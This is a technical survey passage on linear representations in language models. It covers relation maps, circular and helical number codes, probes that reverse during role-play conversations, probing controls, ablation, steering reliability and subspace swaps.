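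This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the average number of joint occurrences was above about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, the link between counts and success was the same early and late in training.

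Frequency also helps a model learn facts, so linear maps might appear wherever the model knows the answers. The relation between stars and their constellations is evidence against this. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but edits worked only 44 per cent of the time, and a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training text. However, only two relations had such a large gap. All of this evidence is correlational. A direct test would require changing how often the pairs occur together in the training text and retraining the model.

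Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link between joint occurrence and faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.46 in OLMo-3-7B, though they measured both the counts and the success of the maps differently. A better predictor was how strongly the subject's state promotes the model's eventual answer before any question is asked. To measure this, they put each subject into the prompt "X is known for", applied a Jacobian averaged over other subjects of the same type, and checked how highly the result ranked the answer. This rank had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations, although the calculation used no information about the relation. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in three of the seven models the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness at least as well.

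Each map is the sum of a constant and a part that depends on the subject, so they also combined the constant for "capital" with the subject part for "largest city". They tested this mixed map on 22 countries where the two cities differ. It gave the correct capital for 12 of them, as many as the original map, while the constant alone gave none. With the opposite mixture, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8.

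A constant can select the relation. Suppose the matrix's output for Australia gives 3 points each to "Canberra" and "Sydney", which the model associates with Australia, and none to "Paris". If the constant for "capital" then gives 2 points to every capital, "Canberra" scores highest with 5 points, against 3 for "Sydney" and 2 for "Paris".

Scoring a map on only the first token of each answer can make it look better than it is. OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they had studied, so a map could score well without identifying any university. Two relations about presidents initially scored 100 per cent because the first token of every year was a blank space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 74 and 79 per cent.

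### An exact map for a single input

The relation maps cover many subjects but are approximate. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, made the opposite trade. The method runs a model on one input and freezes everything that depends on the input in a nonlinear way: the divisors used in normalisation, the attention shares, and the nonlinear factor in each unit. What remains is linear, so the output is

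$$y=\sum_i J_i^+x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the initial vector of token $i$ and $J_i^+$ is a matrix that depends on the whole input. In models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this reproduced the predicted output vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

These matrices differ from ordinary Jacobians. For example, a unit that computes $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used in probes, outputs 1.76 at $x=2$, because $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. Freezing $\sigma$ at 0.88 gives the map "multiply by 0.88", which is exact at $x=2$. The ordinary derivative there is 1.09, because it includes the change in $\sigma$, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. At $x=-2$, however, the frozen map gives −1.76, while the unit outputs −0.24.

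It is easy to construct a matrix that is exact at one input. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/(x\cdot x)$ maps $x$ to $y$, even if $y$ is random. Golden's matrices are more informative because they follow the network's own operations and show how much each token contributed. But they take the frozen factors as given, and much of the network's computation goes into setting those factors.

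A network of two ReLU units shows what this leaves out. Its output is $\text{ReLU}(a+b)+\text{ReLU}(-a-b)$, where the inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1. The output is 2 if the inputs match and 0 if they differ.

| Input | Output | Frozen map |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | a + b |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | −a − b |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Every frozen map is exact for its own input, but none of them contains the matching rule. For example, the map for $(1,1)$ gives −2 for $(-1,-1)$. To find the rule, we have to explain why the map changes between inputs. A map describes the network in general only if it also predicts outputs for inputs that weren't used to make it, as the map for capitals does for new countries.

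Golden also applied SVD to the frozen maps. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most", and the strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one". In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for early layers were unintelligible, but in later layers words like "bridge", "Oakland" and "Golden" appeared, mixed with fragments of computer code. A few singular values were much larger than the rest.

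These singular values show how strongly the matrix would stretch any input vector, but the matrix is valid for only one input, so they need careful interpretation. If that input is perpendicular to the input direction that the matrix stretches most, the largest singular value has no effect on the output.

Some evidence suggests that the maps carry over to other inputs. Golden took a map from a phrase about the Golden Gate and mixed its output into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B as the model continued "Here is a painting of the". The model then described the Golden Gate Bridge. This pilot had three examples. In another, Llama placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon.

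### Why the middle layers?

The proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues describe a study of six properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. Valer and colleagues found that surface features were most linear in early layers and abstract ones in the middle. Several nonlinear arrangements, such as spirals for numbers, were found in the last layer.

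These findings are consistent with the proofs, which concern only the concepts that distinguish possible next words. The model uses the final state at the end of a false sentence to predict the next word, and the sentence's truth may make little difference to that prediction. Also, attention gives later tokens access to a token's middle-layer states, but the model uses its final state only to compute the word scores. A concept that matters only for later tokens is therefore of no use in the final state.

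An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues supports this account. For the sport an athlete plays, the affine map worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, but then its faithfulness dropped sharply. In those prompts, words such as "plays the sport of" came between the name and the answer, so the model had to predict "plays" at the name's last token. When they removed these words so that the sport came straight after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

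This explains why a concept might be present in the middle layers and gone by the end, but not why it should lie along a direction while it is there. One suggestion is that networks tend to represent information so that it takes little computation to retrieve. Heads and hidden units read the stream through matrix products, so they need only a single step to pick up a concept that lies along a direction. Lee and colleagues consider this largely speculative and list the question as open. The tendency also can't be absolute, since GPT-J can name chief executives that no affine map has recovered.

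## When is a concept not a fixed direction?

Some concepts don't fit on a line. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle. Other concepts may lie along different directions in different contexts, so a direction found in one context would mislead an analyst who used it in another.

### The days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such shapes. They grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, so that directions from the same small subspace would end up together. They then plotted the part of each state that one group accounted for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

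If latitude and longitude vary independently, they are two separate one-dimensional concepts, even though points plotted by both spread over a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. When one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

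To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the same task with months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the weekday prompts and 10 of the month prompts right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

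Researchers fitted a matrix for Mistral and Llama that maps the state at the starting day's token to a point on a circle in a plane. They then moved the state to another day's point and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore contains nearly everything these models use to identify the starting day.

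### Three days later

Put Monday at $(1,0)$ and let each day add a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. "Three days later" is then a rotation by three sevenths of a turn:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}-0.90&-0.43\\0.43&-0.90\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix turns Monday into $(-0.90,0.43)$, which is Thursday, and it works for every other day too.

Adding a fixed vector can't move every day forward by three days. The step from Monday to Thursday is $(-1.90,0.43)$, while the step from Tuesday to Friday is $(-1.52,-1.22)$. Adding the first step to Tuesday gives $(-1.28,1.22)$, which is closer to Thursday than to Friday. The seven steps add up to zero because each day is the start of one step and the end of another. The difference of averages, which steered best in the earlier comparisons, is therefore zero here.

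A linear readout can detect a particular day but can't accurately recover its position in the week. A projection onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday perfectly. But if an analyst numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear readout of that number gives 2.0 for Monday, 0.8 for Tuesday and 4.0 for Sunday, instead of 0, 1 and 6.

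The rotation is linear only for a fixed number of days. If the prompt supplies the number, the model has to combine two angles, and

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The right-hand side multiplies coordinates of the two inputs together, which no fixed matrix can do.

The interventions by Engels and colleagues show where the starting day comes from, but not that the models rotate anything. The later layers could turn the day into an answer in some other way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama used ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though models can represent such concepts on a circle.

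### A ring or seven points?

The weekday circle might also represent times between days. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that gave a day and a clock time. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane.

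They also asked the model to predict what time a train would leave on a given day. Moving the day's state along the circle, halfway to the next day, changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore doesn't seem to use small shifts around the circle to predict the time.

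Moving a state around Llama's circle of weekdays in equal steps at an early layer hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the state towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. Llama therefore seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. However, part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model's scores for weekday names, and the experiment tested only weekdays, which already have seven distinct values. Continuous concepts such as colour could behave differently.

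Superposition could put seven yes-or-no features, one for each day of the week, in the same plane, but it wouldn't by itself put them in calendar order. Word co-occurrence can explain the order, as it did for the months.

### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers increase steadily, but their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models correctly solved 77 to 98 per cent of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the state for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix multiplied by a list of nine values: $a$ itself, and

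$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100.$$

A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, or *helix*, and here four circles share one line.

On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 and 17 have the same position. To add 7 and 5, we add their angles to get $252+180=432$ degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 72 degrees, the position of 2, which is the last digit of 12. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 43.2 degrees, the position of 12.

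To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with one wrong number, replaced the state at that number with the state the formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. They compared this increase with the increase from copying over the whole state from the correct problem, or only its first nine principal components.

| Task | Whole state | Nine components | Helix |
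|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a\div5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the same number of principal components, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. For the other three tasks in the table, the helix did worse than the components, so GPT-J probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

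Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The hidden units of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the hidden units use the formula for the cosine of a sum, but they could not isolate that step. As with the weekdays, the evidence for the shape is stronger than the evidence for the rule the model uses to compute with it.

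### Tokens stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code even less like a fixed direction. They trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network with gates, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens from a set of 30. The networks had 48 to 1,024 hidden units, and even the smallest repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly.

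They expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they searched for a rotation of the state that would give each position its own set of axes, then swapped the values along those axes between two sequences and checked whether the output changed accordingly. They also tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the percentage of swaps or edits that produced the intended output.

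| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Layers of different size | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The last row is a test of "onion representations", the code that Csordás and colleagues proposed for the smallest networks. In those networks the gates close gradually as a sequence comes in, so each token enters the state at a smaller size than the one before. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its size indicates its position.

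Suppose there are two tokens, $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, and the network stores the second token at a tenth of its full size:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| *aa* | (1.1, 0) |
| *ab* | (1, 0.1) |
| *ba* | (0.1, 1) |
| *bb* | (0, 1.1) |

The four states lie on a straight line in this order. A threshold in the middle of the line reads the first token. The second token alternates along the line, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, so no single threshold, and therefore no linear probe, can read it. The network can still recover it by outputting the first token, subtracting that token at full size, and reading the token that remains.

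In the networks with 64 units, neither a linear probe nor a probe with a hidden layer could decode the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time decoded it almost perfectly.

The edits by size also worked in the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so their success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The case that the small networks use a code based on size also depends on the linear searches failing in them. Those searches succeeded in equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous outputs as inputs, which suggests that the method can find subspaces in a small network when they exist.

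There are 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions, but storing tokens by size takes only 30 directions. However, the network can then read the tokens only in a set order. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, and it is unclear whether such a code would be useful for more complex tasks.

### Which cases refute linearity?

Lee and colleagues list the circles, the spirals and the layered codes as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but the three challenge it in different ways. A fixed matrix can extract a weekday's two coordinates on the circle, or a number's nine coordinates on the helix. The pair of weekday coordinates is therefore linearly represented by Lee and colleagues' definition, although the day number from 0 to 6 is not. Engels and colleagues also call their circles linear because they lie in a small linear subspace. Circles and spirals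 are therefore counterexamples only to the claim that every concept varies along a single line.

In the layered code, the state is still a sum of token vectors multiplied by sizes, so it fits what Garg and colleagues call linear representation. But it doesn't allow linear access, because "*a* in first place" and "*a* in second place" lie along the same line and no projection can separate them. A larger subspace wouldn't help a linear probe, since the two-unit example already uses the whole space.

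A concept can also need several directions without having an unusual shape. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats a concept such as "bird" as a region where a state passes several linear tests at once, such as having feathers and laying eggs. Suppose a state qualifies only if both its coordinates are positive. Then $(1,1)$ qualifies, while $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ don't. But $(1,1)$ is the midpoint of the other two, so any linear reading of it is the average of theirs, and no single threshold can accept $(1,1)$ and reject both of the others. Two probes, one for each coordinate, classify all three correctly.

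### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

All these shapes could still be the same in every sentence. Smolensky doubted this for concepts in general, using an example from Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of neural networks. In a 1984 debate, Pylyshyn suggested that a network's representation of coffee is its representation of a cup with coffee minus its representation of a cup without coffee.

Smolensky subtracted an empty cup from a cup with coffee, using an imagined set of features. The cup with coffee activates features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor", "upright container with a handle" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Subtracting the empty cup removes the container feature and leaves the rest. The result represents coffee in the context of a cup, because the contact with porcelain depends on both the coffee and the cup. Replacing the cup with a can, a tree or a man gives a different vector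 for coffee each time.

He concluded that the vectors for coffee have only a "family resemblance". They have enough in common to affect processing similarly, so "coffee" can play much the same role across contexts without having exactly the same vector.

The following simplified features show what this means for a fixed direction. The can holds roasted beans.

| Coffee in | Hot liquid | Roasted smell | Beans | On a branch |
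|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cosine is 0.5 between cup and can and between can and tree, but cup and tree have nothing in common. The probe $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ still gives exactly 1 for all three. Writing the concept is harder, because the average vector is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, and adding it to an empty cup would produce a mixture of warm liquid, beans and a bit of branch. A fixed probe can therefore detect a concept in many contexts even when no fixed vector can add it correctly.

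If the vectors for different contexts are linearly independent, some probe gives 1 for all of them. The probe must also give the same reading for all the contexts without coffee, which requires more dimensions. But if one context reverses the vector from $v$ to $-v$, no probe can give 1 for both, because a probe that gives 1 for $v$ must give −1 for $-v$.

Weekdays depend on context much less than coffee does in Smolensky's example. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of 16-token passages of web text ending in a day. States for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. The researchers then replaced the final day in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven states from each state, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius. Squared distances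 add up when the causes are independent, so about seven eighths of the squared scatter came from context moving all seven days together. The difference between Monday and Tuesday is therefore roughly the same vector in most passages.

### Factuality in a conversation

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, context changes the representation of coffee but never turns it into its opposite. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction for factuality can reverse completely in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, entered "Yes" or "No" as its answer, and recorded the model's state at that word. A linear probe learned to distinguish true answers from false ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

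The model was then told that it was "opposite day" and shown two examples of wrong answers. On new questions, the probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, still labelled by which answer was true. They tested the new probe during two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it describes chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe remained mostly correct on general questions, but its readings reversed on questions about each conversation's topic.

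The model's own answers also changed. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions and from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras. This case is more convincing than the one about consciousness, because the true answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed.

In a script where two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the representation changes to suit the role the model is playing. Most of the conversations were scripts that Gemma hadn't written, so the change can happen even when the model doesn't produce the text. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one. The researchers tested only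 a few conversations, and they don't know what mechanism causes the reversals.

### Would a better probe help?

These probes may have failed because their training data was too narrow, or because a single direction was too small. The opposite-day experiment tests the first explanation. A probe trained on broader data handled opposite day, so the state must contain a direction for the truth of general questions that doesn't reverse with the instruction. But the same probe failed on questions about the topics of new conversations. Training on many role-play conversations might fix those cases too, though Lampinen and colleagues didn't try it.

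Whether broader data can work depends on what the state contains. Suppose we code true as +1 and false as −1, and an ordinary role as +1 and an inverted role as −1. If the state contains only the role and the product of truth and role, a probe has to multiply these two numbers to recover the truth. This is the matching rule again, which no linear probe can compute. A larger subspace would help only if it included truth as a separate coordinate.

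Reversing the probe's readings whenever the model plays a role wouldn't work either. In the same conversation, readings for questions about the topic reversed while readings for general questions kept their sign, so an analyst would also have to know which questions the role affected.

Relabelling the concept made the linear probe work in the Othello network, and it might help here too. "The answer that fits this role" could have a stable direction even if "the true answer" does not. Finding that direction would help predict what the model will say, but it would not help detect a false answer that fits the role.

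For coffee, an analyst could replace the single direction with a subspace. SVD of the three vectors in the example shows that the best single direction accounts for 57 per cent of their total squared length, two directions for 90 per cent and three for all of it. The perfect fit with three directions is guaranteed, since any three vectors fit in three dimensions. A subspace describes the concept only if it also contains the vectors from contexts the analyst didn't use to find it. Probes need the same kind of test, holding out whole contexts and not just individual questions.

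### Directions that move during training

Further training can also change a direction. Nabi (2026) studied this in *Beyond Fixed Directions* because a recent training method, DiRL, finds a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation and keeps it fixed during reinforcement learning. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, using 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length.

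Linear probes separated the two groups almost perfectly in both models, but the direction from one group's average to the other's had changed considerably. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45 when averaged over the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and it fell to 0.17 around the middle layers.

Those scores come from probes fitted separately to each model, so they don't show whether the old direction would still work on the new model, though it might. Suppose the groups' averages are ten standard deviations apart along the new direction and the noise is the same in every direction. Along an old direction that has a cosine of 0.45 with the new one, the averages would still be 4.5 standard deviations apart, enough to classify about 99 per cent of examples correctly. When groups are this distinct, many directions can separate them. Even within the original model, the difference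 of averages and the probe direction had an average cosine of only 0.85.

A classifier that used only the words in each prompt predicted the prompt's label correctly 96 per cent of the time, so the direction could largely represent mathematical vocabulary rather than reasoning.

Nabi also found that the states had changed, with an average cosine of 0.49 between the old and new states for the same prompt in the last layer. The direction for reasoning may just have moved with them. To check this, one could fit a linear map between the two models on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did to transfer probes, and see whether the map takes the old direction to the new one.

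## How can one tell whether the network uses a direction?

Linear probes separated maths problems from factual questions almost perfectly in both of the models that Nabi compared. The states therefore contain the difference, but the probes' success doesn't show that later layers use it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the state $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and the output is $2h_2+h_3$, so the network copies its input. A probe can read $x$ perfectly from the first unit, but that unit has no effect on the output.

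Researchers test for use by intervening on the state. They remove a direction, add a multiple of it, or swap in its value from a run on another input $x'$. In this network, the interventions give the following outputs:

| Unit | Can a probe read $x$? | Set to 0 | Add 1 | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Second | No | $x$ | $x+2$ | $x$ |
| Third | Yes | 0 | $x+1$ | $x'$ |

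The network normally uses only the third unit. Adding to the second unit also changes the output, even though that unit is always zero when the network runs without intervention.

### Probes that memorise

A high probe score can also come from what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For a *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. No rule of English predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

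They used states from the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The largest probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, which could easily come from memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

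*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that states can't contain the answers to a random task. Each label in such a task depends only on the word, so a state that identifies the word also determines its label. Low selectivity may therefore result from what the states contain rather than from a fault in the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the states, which penalises memorising a separate label for every word.

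These controls help establish what a probe can read, but they don't test whether the network uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in the model Chameleon-7B, a probe along a single direction was informative throughout the first 16 layers, but intervening along that direction had by far its clearest effect at one of those layers. It also reports that in part of another model, BAGEL, a probe worked in some layers where intervening along a single direction had no effect.

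### Removing a direction

To remove a direction $v$ of length one, subtract the state's projection onto it:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

For example, removing the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ from the state $(3,1)$ leaves $(1,-1)$. This removal sets every state's reading along $v$ to zero. If the readings are normally about 10, zero is unusual and could disrupt the output for that reason alone. Replacing each reading with the average reading avoids this.

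According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Elazar and colleagues tested whether models depend on the features that probes find. They located a feature's direction with a linear probe, removed that direction and measured the change in the model's performance.

However, removing a probe's direction may not remove the concept. In the earlier example with four directions, the two classes averaged $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the best probe, along $(1,-0.8)$, classified 95 per cent of states correctly. After we remove that direction, a new probe still classifies 68 per cent correctly. If we instead remove the difference of averages, $(1,0)$, a new probe does no better than chance, because the classes then have the same average and the same spread. An analyst should therefore train a new probe after each removal.

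Removing a direction can also leave the output unchanged because the network has a second copy of the information. Suppose two units both hold +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the network writes "is" when their sum is positive. Silencing one unit changes no answers, even though the network uses both. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

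If removing a direction lowers performance, the direction may have carried something else as well. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that an intervention should be complete, affecting the whole target property, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. Removing random directions from the same layer provides a baseline for the drop in performance.

### When adding a vector works

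Adding a direction changes the state to $h'=h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output changes, later layers respond to $v$, but the network may not normally use $v$, as the second unit in the copying network shows. Adding a direction works better for some readable concepts than for others.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between broader and narrower concepts in four models. The relations were linearly readable in all four, with accuracies of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. But in Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only a weak effect on the predicted words.

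In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for state measurements that predict how well adding a vector works. They tested six models on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, using the difference of averages $d$ as the added vector. For each set and layer, they plotted the model's preference for the desired answer against $\alpha$ and took the slope as the measure of success.

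The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_++\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+$ is the total variance of the states with the property, added up over all axes, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-$ is the same for those without it. In the four-direction example, this is $4/(2+2)=1$. The table shows the range of correlations with success across the six models.

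| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Average cosine between $d$ and each pair's difference | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| How few random dimensions suffice to separate the classes | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Number of dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial states from known, overlapping features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely $d$ matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features. Added vectors may therefore fail mainly because the estimated direction is wrong. The results are correlations from multiple-choice answers rather than free text. The ratio also changes if we stretch one axis of the state space, so it doesn't depend on the network's function alone.

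Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that about a third of answers moved the opposite way from what was intended. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs pointed the same way and when the two classes were well separated along $d$. Changing the style of the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar success, so better prompts may not be enough to prevent these failures.

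Braun also found that trained classifiers could separate the classes almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a behaviour can be readable but hard to control, because the classifiers were scored on the same 1,000 states they were trained on, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

### Swapping part of a state

A swap avoids having to choose a strength. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the states for two inputs, and let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span a subspace. Copying A's part of that subspace into B gives

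$$h_B'=h_B+VV^\top(h_A-h_B).$$

Suppose A is "The keys next to the counter" and B is "The key next to the counter". If the subspace holds grammatical number and the network uses it, the next word for B should change from "is" to "are", while everything else about B stays the same. This prediction is more specific than a fall in accuracy.

*Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the subspace. The analyst first proposes an algorithm with a variable such as "number of the subject". Training then adjusts $V$ so that swaps in the network change its output as swapping the variable would change the algorithm's. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer on unseen examples. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn the size of the subspace too.

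Because this training rewards only the right output, it can find a subspace that the network doesn't normally use. In the copying network, the inputs 5 and 1 give the states $(5,0,5)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Swapping the component along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from the first state into the second gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2\times2+1=5$, as it would be if $v$ carried the input. But the first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is normally zero. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and adds half of it to the second, which produces the new output.

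### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the hidden units of layer 8 contribute little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in those hidden units and another in the residual stream, then swapped states between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

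The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, and how many answers it flipped.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

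Swapping every hidden unit slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping just one direction among them removed almost half of the preference for it. Many directions could behave this way. The layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden space's dimensions can't affect the layer's output by themselves, although they can still differ between sentences.

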